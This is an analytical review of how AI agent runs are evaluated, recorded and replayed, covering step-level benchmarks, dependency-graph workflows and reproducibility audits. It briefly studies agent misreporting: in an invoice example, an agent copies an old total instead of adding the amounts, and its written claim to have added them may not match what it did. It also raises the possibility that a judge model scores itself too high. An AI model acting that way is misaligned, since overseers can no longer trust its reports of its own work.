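In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label individual steps of agents' runs. Their benchmark has 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. They kept only tasks whose later subgoals depend on earlier ones.

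Their instructions to the labellers include a task with four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. For each step of a run, the labellers answer four questions:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on, if any?
2. Could the agent complete that subgoal in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress?
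4. Did the step complete the subgoal?

If the agent clicks "New Slide" and a slide appears, the step makes progress on the second subgoal and completes it. If the click misses the button, the step still targets that subgoal but makes no progress. A step can be assigned only to the current subgoal or the next one, so the labels poorly describe steps where an agent goes back to repair earlier work.

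The labellers produced 67,264 labels and needed 5 to 20 hours per task. That is too slow for testing every new model, so Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. The model receives the whole run in one request, including the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. It matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether the agent completed a subgoal, nearly as often as an independent human reviewer (95.6%).

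The judge was much weaker on the second and third questions. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The judge scored 61.9 on whether a subgoal was possible and 74.7 on whether a step made progress, while the human reviewer scored 91.6 and 94.1. The judge also marked too few subgoal attempts as impossible, 5.1% compared with 15.3% for people.

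OSWorld-Pro's main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap of about 8 points doesn't show how many of its OSWorld passes were flawed. For example, OSWorld-Pro tasks need an average of 3.45 applications, while OSWorld tasks need 1.34. The step labels are more informative than this comparison.

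| Model | Tasks fully completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Clicks that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 39.0% |

The first three models are too close to rank by completed tasks, since each score comes from a single run and has a margin of about five points. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than the Claude models, which suggests that its failed runs usually got further. MiniMax M3 often clicked in the wrong place, such as beside the button that closes a window. Its keyboard actions made progress 78.2% of the time, nearly 50 points more than its clicks, so its developers have good reason to work on clicking first. The click figures depend on the judge's weaker progress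 labels, but that probably can't explain such a large gap.

Step labels also reveal waste in successful runs. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 irrelevant steps. An evaluator that checks only the final files would give this run the same score as a direct one.

A model used as a judge might score itself too high. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, ranked itself below four Claude models. This is only weak evidence against bias, because the model could still have inflated its own score by a few points.

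In the invoice task, a subgoal such as "open all three invoices" would catch the guessing run. It would not catch an agent that opens them and then copies February's total instead of adding the three totals, because addition changes nothing on the screen. To detect that error, the judge would have to rely on the agent's written reasoning.

### Websites that track what each click accomplished

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) builds the tracking into the websites, so it doesn't need a judge. Its benchmark, WebStep, has ten imitation sites, including a shop, an email service and a code repository, with 180 tasks on each.

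Their method, *semantic state tracking*, records what the agent accomplished as well as where it clicked. Each site has an underlying deterministic model whose state has two parts: the agent's position, including the page, search terms, filters and open windows, and the information the site has revealed to the agent about each item, such as a product's price or seller.

When the agent clicks or types, the page forwards the input to this model. The model moves to its next state, and the software redraws the page from that state. A series of clicks and keystrokes can therefore appear in the record as one action, such as "create issue". The record is exact because the same state produces both the record and the page.

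A fixed *world seed* generates the data for each task, so every agent finds the same products or messages. Exactly one item meets all the requirements. Many tasks contain decoys that look right in search results but differ in a detail on their own page, so the agent has to open the pages and compare them to identify the right item.

This design separates finding the item from acting on it. *Exploration success* means the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. *Execution success* is the share of those runs in which the agent then completed the task.

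| Agent | Overall success | Exploration success | Execution success | Average interface actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

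The three small agents have almost the same overall success but different weaknesses. UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but then makes more mistakes with it. Fara takes the fewest steps and sees the least of the relevant information, so it seems to search too little.

The differences between agents grow as tasks get harder. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the OpenAI and Anthropic agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other four lost 26% to 49%.

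Chung and colleagues also compare successful and failed runs of the same task. They find the last state the two runs shared and examine what each agent did next. In some failures the agent finished too early, and in others it continued past where the successful run had finished. In the rest it took a wrong turn, most often by opening the page of an unsuitable item. Mistakes in using filters accounted for 31% of GUI-Owl's wrong turns.

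However, the first difference between two runs isn't always the mistake. Both actions may be reasonable at that point, and the failed run may go wrong later. A similar problem affects the study's comparison of skills, which checks whether an agent used the types of action in a reference solution. On the question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent used the expected navigation actions 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's but opened items for inspection 6.7 points less often. But an agent that reached the answer by another valid route would appear to lack a skill.

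Two features of the test set-up also affect the scores. An agent passes if it reaches the right item with enough information to act, even if it never takes the final action. Chung and colleagues introduced this rule because some agents, such as Fara, consistently failed at the final action. The overall success rates therefore include some unfinished tasks. Anthropic's agent also received a list of the page's interactive elements, whereas the others worked from screenshots, so its lead over OpenAI's agent may come partly from the harness.

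The fixed seeds make the sites reproducible but not the complete runs. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling and changes in a company's service can still alter what an agent does. They ran the three small agents at temperature zero and Qwen3.5 at 0.7. They couldn't guarantee exact repetition for the two commercial agents, though they report little variation between repeated runs. Repeated runs are therefore needed to show whether a wrong turn in one recorded run is typical of the agent.

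### Replaying actions does not replay decisions

Most benchmarks don't have built-in tracking, so researchers have to examine saved runs with other tools. AgentLab's viewer, AgentXRay, shows one step at a time, with the goal, observation, prompt and agent's action. A researcher can use it to find, for example, the step where the agent first misread a page.

AgentLab's ReproducibilityAgent replays a saved run with the same task seeds. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues intend it to detect changes in a benchmark, especially one that uses live websites.

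During a replay, the environment still computes T, but each action *a*ₜ comes from a saved list instead of the policy π, so the replay would work even if the model no longer existed. Matching observations show that the environment behaved as before along that path, but they provide no evidence that the agent would choose the path again.

Suppose a tester replays the checking run after the supplier has corrected the third invoice. The replay opens all three invoices, and the prompt comparison shows the changed amount. The replay still types the old total, because the recording contains those keystrokes. Repeating the agent's *procedure* would mean adding the amounts again, but the replay repeats only its actions. If the tester replays the guessing run, the comparison shows no difference, because that run never opened an invoice.

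To test the decision, a researcher has to give the model the saved prompt from that step and let it choose again. The researcher has to do this more than once because sampling is random. The test also requires the same model version and any encrypted reasoning that the model carried over from earlier steps.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can repeat or check a run only if its publishers disclose enough about it, and benchmark papers often disclose less than AgentLab and BrowserGym do. AgentLab saves software versions and scores in a shared journal, and BrowserGym's leaderboard can show the range of scores other people got when they repeated a result.

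*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts with two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests without an environment, such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

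The audit covers five fields:

- *Identity*: the benchmark's version, the tasks used and the version of the evaluator
- *Harness*: the software around the model, its prompt, tools and stopping rule, and the exact environment image
- *Inference settings*: the model, how it sampled its output, the number of attempts and the date
- *Cost*: tokens, time or money
- *Failures*: a count of each type of failure

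Each field scores 1 if the paper or its public code discloses the information, 0.5 if it discloses only part of it, and 0 if it discloses none. The overall score is the unweighted average of the fields. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. The four benchmarks below are the ones covered most closely in earlier sections.

| Disclosed? | AgentBench | WebArena | OSWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
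| Identity | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Harness | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Inference settings | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Cost | no | no | no | no |
| Failures | yes | partly | no | no |
| Overall score | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified its environment by a digest, a code calculated from the contents of a container image. Several gave only a tag, a name that the maintainers can later attach to a different image, so someone who follows the same installation instructions a year later may get different software.

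The gap between the agent papers and the older tests comes mainly from the cost and identity fields. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, pulls down the agent papers' average, but in their own figures, removing that field lowers the average from 0.38 to 0.36.

The audit is a pilot study, and its scores are rough. One person scored each paper once, and some decisions were close. AgentBench, for example, received full marks for inference settings even though it gives no seed or evaluation date. The auditor couldn't open the web version of the OSWorld paper and scored it from the abstract and the code's documentation, so its score of 0.30 may be too low. The audit's text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for identity, but its table gives AgentBench 1.

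The audit measures only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean an experiment was bad. It also covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the many later reports of scores on them. The two clearest gaps, cost and image digests, don't depend much on the auditor's judgment. They would also be easy to close, because a harness can write this information to a file at the end of each run. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide changes of about 30 lines that add this to BrowserGym and another open-source harness.

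### What a complete transcript still leaves out

Even if a tester publishes everything, the agent's written reasoning may not match what produced the action. Chung and colleagues measured which types of action an agent used, rather than whether each action achieved what the agent intended, because they argue that intentions are "difficult to infer faithfully from model-generated rationales". This is their reason for choosing the method, not an experimental finding about how often explanations are wrong. With Claude models, the readable text is even further removed from what produced the action, because it is another model's summary of the reasoning. If an agent writes "I added the three invoices" before entering 4,310, that is evidence about its method, but it doesn't prove that the number came from the sum.

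A transcript also doesn't show which earlier item a later step used. When the agent enters 4,310, its prompt may contain February's total and all three invoices, and a log of that model call would list all of them as input. A researcher could change the third invoice in the saved prompt and rerun the call several times. If the total changes accordingly, the model is probably using the invoices. But a hundred-step run would need many such tests, and they would show how the model behaves in new calls, not what it did in the original one. It would be simpler for the harness to record each step's inputs during the run, for example in a dependency graph.

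## Making the agent's own workflow reproducible

Rosen and Rosen propose a dependency graph of this kind and call the method *execution lineage*. It divides the agent's work into steps, each of which declares its inputs before it runs and stores its output when it finishes. When something changes, the software reruns only the affected steps and reuses the stored outputs of the others.

### A key for every step

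Arrows in the graph run from each step to the steps that use its output. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the graph is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. A step may read only its declared inputs. It can involve several model calls, drafts and checks, but later steps can read only the single output it publishes. An ordinary agent loop has no such boundaries, because drafts, tool results and answers accumulate in one transcript.

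Each step *v* gets a key:

*k*ᵥ = *h*(*σ*ᵥ, *x*ᵥ, {*k*ᵤ})

Here *σ*ᵥ is the step's specification, such as its prompt and model settings, *x*ᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and {*k*ᵤ} is the set of keys of the steps directly before it. The function *h* combines these into one short code, the step's key, and the same values always give the same key. If the key matches one in storage, the software returns the stored output. Otherwise it runs the step.

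In Rosen and Rosen's example workflow, retrieval gathers sources, analysis draws findings from them, and synthesis writes the report. The analysis key contains the retrieval key, and the synthesis key contains the analysis key, so a change at one step changes its key and the key of every later step.

| What changes | Retrieval key | Analysis key | Synthesis key | Steps that run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
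| the synthesis prompt | same | same | new | synthesis |
| the analysis prompt | same | new | new | analysis, synthesis |
| a source | new | new | new | all three |
| a document that no step uses | same | same | same | none |

In the invoice task, three steps could each read one invoice, a fourth could add the amounts and a fifth could enter the total. When the supplier corrects the third invoice to $1,560, the keys for the first two steps stay the same, so the software returns their stored results, $1,200 and $1,450. It then reads the third invoice again, adds the amounts and enters the new total of $4,210.

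The graph could also have prevented the guessing run. If the adding step declares only the three invoice amounts as inputs, the model never receives February's total and can't copy it. But a designer might include that total so the model can check whether the new figure is plausible, and then the model could copy it. The arrows show what a step could read, which isn't always what determined its output.

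The keys describe how a step was set up, not what it produced. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a source, all three keys change and all three steps run again, even when retrieval extracts the same facts as before. This wastes work but does no harm. A more serious error can occur when a live web page changes and the input to retrieval is only its address. The key stays the same, so the software returns the old page. Rosen and Rosen promise reproducible outputs only for fixed inputs, a fixed model and fixed tool results, so their guarantee doesn't cover a changing page. A workflow built on the open web would have to download each page again and hash its contents before deciding what to reuse.

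### Two updates to a telehealth memo

Rosen and Rosen tested execution lineage on a policy memo about whether a health system should offer more remote visits for behavioral health and chronic care. The graph version included background documents on use, reimbursement, operations and costs; a table of claims; an analysis of the tensions between them; recommendation criteria; and the final memo.

The experiment had two updates. The irrelevant update added material about recruiting and staffing, a neighboring topic that the memo did not depend on, so the correct response was to leave the memo unchanged. The relevant update changed the recommendation criteria to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year and that controls on use be in place before chronic-care visits could grow. The implementation plan and the memo had to change, but the background documents did not.

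GPT-5.2 carried out each update under three conditions, three times each, for 18 runs in total:

- *Loop*: the model received the old memo, the current sources and an ordinary request for an update.
- *Loop with edit notice*: the model also received a description of what had changed.
- *Graph replay*: the system received the edit notice, the dependency graph, a list of steps to rerun and the stored documents.

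After the irrelevant update, only graph replay left the memo alone.

| Condition | Memo kept exactly | Recruiting material got into the memo | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 11,655 | 33.5 s |
| Loop with edit notice | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 11,694 | 55.0 s |
| Graph replay | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 382 | 7.9 s |

After the relevant update, every memo included the new constraint, but the memos differed in how well they agreed with the other documents. A judging model scored this agreement from 0 to 1.

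| Condition | Memo includes the constraint | Consistency across documents | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 11,404 | 38.7 s |
| Loop with edit notice | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 11,464 | 31.1 s |
| Graph replay | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 8,461 | 73.6 s |

Graph replay took about twice as long here because it updated the later documents one after another, in two model calls, and wrote more text. An evaluator that read only the memos would have passed all nine runs. Rosen and Rosen conclude that a loop can produce a good final document without keeping the body of work well maintained.

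### How far the result goes

Graph replay produced exact copies in all three runs because of its design. The memo's key hadn't changed, so the software returned the stored file. Each run still included one model call, averaging about 440 output tokens, but the model didn't rewrite the memo. A command that copies a file would have preserved it just as exactly. The software did have to establish that the recruiting material was irrelevant, but it read this from a graph that already had no arrow from recruiting to the memo. If a staff shortage should have limited the expansion, graph replay would still have kept the outdated memo in all three runs. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that mistakes in the graph can reduce graph replay's advantage.

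The loops also had less information, since they never received the graph. They were prompted for an updated memo, which makes a model more likely to write one. These differences were deliberate, because the experiment compares whole systems rather than holding the prompts equal. But it leaves out an obvious competitor, a loop that receives the same graph and is allowed to answer that no change is needed. Rosen and Rosen expect that loops that track their state better could close some of the gap.

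The 0.50 for consistency has a similar weakness, because the loops were required only to deliver a memo, not to revise the criteria and the plan along with it. The published results give no figure for the loops on three of the measures for the relevant update, such as how well the background documents were preserved, so graph replay's perfect scores on those measures can't be compared with the loops' performance.

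Three runs are also very few. If recruiting material gets into the memo in three runs out of three, the true rate could be anything from about 29% to 100%. The experiment used one model and one subject, and two employees of ThruWire designed both the method and the test. They call it a study of a mechanism and don't claim that graphs produce better memos. Read that way, it shows that the mechanism works when the graph is right, but not how much better a graph is than a well-built loop.

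Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, made a fairer comparison. Their software handles corrections that arrive while an agent is still working. It records which fields of the shared data each step reads, so nobody has to specify the dependencies by hand. The main competitor, *suffix recomputation*, uses the same records but reruns everything from the earliest affected step onward. Suppose the invoice agent formats the spreadsheet's headings after reading the third invoice. If that invoice changes, suffix recomputation formats the headings again, while the software's selective recomputation leaves them alone.

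In applications built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agents as graphs, selective recomputation needed 43.6% fewer model calls than suffix recomputation and 56.0% fewer than a full restart. With another framework, LLMCompiler, it needed 31.3% and 40.6% fewer calls, but used only 5.8% and 7.9% fewer tokens. When Qi and colleagues replayed revisions to real code, selective recomputation redid about 13% less work than suffix recomputation, with no clear difference in total time. In all 15,939 runs, the result matched that of starting over with the latest instructions. If the records of what a step read are incomplete, the software falls back to suffix recomputation or a full restart, which takes longer but keeps the result correct.

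Dependency information therefore saves work even when both sides have it, though Qi and colleagues were also testing their own system. How often such savings are available is less certain. Only 118 of 5,825 recorded sessions with coding agents showed work in progress when a queued message was waiting. In a close reading of 30 such messages, 20 were real revisions, and only six of those seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. The sample was chosen to find different types of revision, so it can't give a reliable percentage.

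### Restoring an output and producing it again

Graph replay restored the memo but did not show that GPT-5.2 would write the same memo again. At a temperature of 0.7, the model almost certainly wouldn't. Developers use "replay" for both restoring an earlier output and running the model again, which makes the two easy to confuse.

In LangGraph, replay means running steps again. The framework saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the workflow's state, after each round of steps, and a developer can resume from any checkpoint. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that model calls after the checkpoint "may return different results". By contrast, Temporal (2025), a company whose software lets long-running programs recover from crashes, uses the word to mean rerunning the agent's control code from the start with the recorded model decisions, without asking the model again. In the company's example, a travel-booking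 agent has booked a flight to Whistler in Canada and crashes before finding a hotel. If the agent started over without the record, it might book a second flight, to Japan. With the record, it resumes by looking for hotels in Whistler.

Two research systems combine restoring and rerunning in other ways. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which recorded steps to run live. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself return to an earlier point when it is stuck.

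| Method | What comes from storage | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Execution lineage | outputs of steps with an unchanged key | steps with a new key |
| LangGraph's replay | results before the chosen checkpoint | every later step, including model calls |
| Temporal's recovery | all recorded model and tool results | the control code, then new steps |
| Chronicle's full replay | every recorded model and tool result | the code between them |
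| Chronicle's cut-point replay | the results the developer keeps | the chosen steps, with new code |
| AgentRewind | the agent's context and files at a checkpoint | everything after it, with notes on the failed attempt |

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what an exact restoration requires. The task, starting state and code must be fixed. The code between calls must behave the same way whenever it gets the same results. The record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Before returning a recorded result, the software must check that the request matches the original. The model doesn't have to be deterministic, so a workflow can be exactly replayable even if none of its model calls would give the same result again.

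A recording is less useful once the agent departs from it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed list of tool responses fails if the agent makes different requests. Chronicle stops with an error when a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before. It is meant for testing repairs, and its cut-point replay takes the model's original request from the record and sends it to the repaired tool. In one of six recorded incidents, a customer wanted to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, and the tool sold 1,000 shares for about $190,000. In all six, the test failed with the old tool and passed with the repaired one. A test that took every result from storage failed both before and after the repair, because the repaired tool never ran. Chawla and Koul simulated all the model calls, so they tested the recording mechanism but not its behavior with a real model.

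AgentRewind comes closest to saving the agent's memory and environment together. In the notation used earlier, its checkpoints store both *m*ₜ and *s*ₜ, whereas a benchmark's reset restores only *s*₀. However, the stored environment is one folder and its contents, so AgentRewind can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email or cancel a purchase.

### Silent updates and closed model calls

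If a company replaces a model without changing its name, the key stays the same because the model name, settings and inputs are the same, and the software still returns the stored outputs. This is harmless until an input changes. The new model then runs some of the steps while the rest of the workflow still uses outputs from the old one, and nobody can tell from the keys that the results come from two different models.

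Other records have the same gap. Chronicle stores the model version and sampling settings with every call, and a similar system described below stores the model's name, provider and temperature. These details reveal a change to the model only if the provider announces it. Developers who run an open model themselves can solve the problem by adding a hash of the model's files to the specification. Those who use a hosted model could send it a few stored prompts every week, repeating each one many times because answers vary anyway, and look for a shift in the answers.

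The graph also doesn't show what happens inside a model call. Chronicle's record holds a step's input and output but, as Chawla and Koul put it, "not the work inside it", so it couldn't show whether the model really added the three invoice amounts. Smaller steps reduce the problem, and some steps don't need a model. A line of code can add three numbers and give the same sum every time. Researchers can test the other steps by changing one and rerunning what follows. Liu and Li (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services limit this test. The test then requires snapshots of the environment and random seeds, which a text history can't supply.

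### Provenance: asking the record questions

Scientists who run large computations had a similar need long before language-model agents existed. *Workflow provenance* is a record of what a computation did, when, where, how and on whose behalf. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) distinguishes *prospective* provenance, the planned structure of a workflow, from *retrospective* provenance, the record of what actually happened. In the paper's chemistry example, the record of one step lists the molecule fragments and energies it used, the bond energy it produced, its start and end times and the computer it ran on.

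Such records soon grow too large to read, so Souza and colleagues built an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. On 20 test questions, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.06 with a basic prompt to 0.97 when the prompt included examples, a description of the data and written guidelines. In a live demonstration with ethanol, the agent correctly named the bond that needs the most energy to break. But when asked how many atoms the original molecule has, it also counted the atoms in all the fragments and answered 81 instead of 9. Even with a complete record, users can get a wrong answer if the agent misinterprets the question.

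The same group extended the record to agents' decisions in *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), which links each prompt and response to the input data and to whatever used the result. They apply this to a metal 3D printer whose settings GPT-4o chooses for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices. If layer 40 comes out badly, an engineer can follow the links back to a poor decision at layer 12. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* argues that the record should also cover models without prompts, such as classifiers that steer an experiment, and should connect each decision to the rule behind it and to its consequences.

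Execution lineage uses the same kind of information as provenance, but to determine what to run next rather than to explain existing work. For long projects, *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) adds a record of the documents themselves, including which versions replaced which and what now depends on them. With only a record of the computations, a colleague who opens the project folder a year later might know how each draft was produced but not which one is current.

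### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Under execution lineage, the model writes the content of each step but doesn't choose which steps exist, so a graph suits work whose steps are known in advance. In the GAIA question about two astronauts, by contrast, the agent can't know whose training group to look up until it has identified the person in the photograph, and a failed search may call for a different approach. Rosen and Rosen accept that open-ended discovery, brainstorming and the early stages of a vague problem may go better in a free loop. They recommend a graph once the stages repeat, the intermediate results are worth keeping and people keep asking for changes.

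Temporal's sample code shows that an agent's run can be recorded reliably even when its steps aren't planned in advance. The model picks the next tool in each round, and the software saves the choice and the result, so the agent can recover after a crash. However, this loop doesn't support selective updating. Each model call receives the whole history, so every step depends on all the steps before it. If an early result changes, every later step may be wrong, and the software has to rerun them all (suffix recomputation). A dependency graph reduces this rerunning only to the extent that steps don't need the full history.

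*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests controlling the agent's result but not how the agent produces it. Before a run, the designer decides which properties of the result later steps will use. For a code change, these might be its behavior in tests, the interfaces it affects and any new dependencies. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on those properties, even if they differ in other ways. Each result stays provisional until it passes a fixed check. This avoids preserving details that don't matter, such as the exact wording of a code comment.

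It is difficult to choose which properties to check. If the next step in the invoice task uses only the total, the run that checked and the run that guessed are equivalent, and both pass. To reject the guess, the check would have to require the three amounts as well as the total and confirm that they add up. Designers of benchmark evaluators face the same problem.

Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage on repeated agent runs in regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to fixed sequences of states, forcing its tool choices and checking the output had mixed effects on reproducibility. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran.

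### Benchmarks that keep the work

AgentBench, WebArena and OSWorld can't show whether a reproducible workflow matters, because they score each task separately, and a reset removes the documents, databases and half-finished decisions that a second revision would build on. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) argues that for agents with a lasting workspace, it matters whether the environment is still coherent and recoverable after many actions, as well as whether the agent chooses the right next action.

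*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives agents database, Linux and knowledge-graph tasks in a fixed order, and can include records of recent successes in the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the success rate on database tasks rose from 19% without these records to 78% with 64 of them. On Linux tasks, it rose from 43% to a peak of 50%, then fell with more records. Stronger models benefited less, and Qwen2.5-32B did worse with records than without them at every number tested.

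LifelongAgentBench carries the agent's experience, *m*, from one task to the next and resets the environment's state, *s*. Although the paper describes that state as persistent, its software deletes the database tables and replaces the Linux container after each task. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent learns from earlier tasks, but not whether it maintains earlier work.

MettleBench, which Zhuang and colleagues built to test AgentRewind, has 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it hasn't met. It keeps working on the same files until the task ends, so a later repair can break something that worked before. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks. It did better when it could rewind than when it had to continue from its mistakes or start over.

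*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, tests the longest series of changes. The researchers had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Every edit can be reversed. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them again. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing reference answers. Each model went through ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and the scores measure how much of the original survived.

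| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20, so a test that stops after one revision would have missed the difference. Compounding the early loss doesn't predict the later score. If GPT-5.2 had lost 7.3% of what remained on every round trip, about 47% would have survived, but the actual figure was 66%. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do less damage. The results also varied by field, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss.

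Rosen and Rosen used GPT-5.2, and its losses in this test support their advice not to regenerate a document without a reason. The losses don't show that a graph would have prevented the damage, because the edits were meant to transform the documents and a graph would have had to run them too. A graph could only have protected other documents that no edit needed to touch.

Rosen and Rosen tested one update at a time and leave open whether small inconsistencies build up over many updates. To test this, a benchmark would have to reset the environment only once, before the first revision, and let the changes accumulate. It could take a snapshot after each revision and check whether the right documents had changed, the others were still identical, and all of them agreed with one another. Some revisions should require no change. Every agent, with or without a graph, should receive the same information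 about what depends on what.
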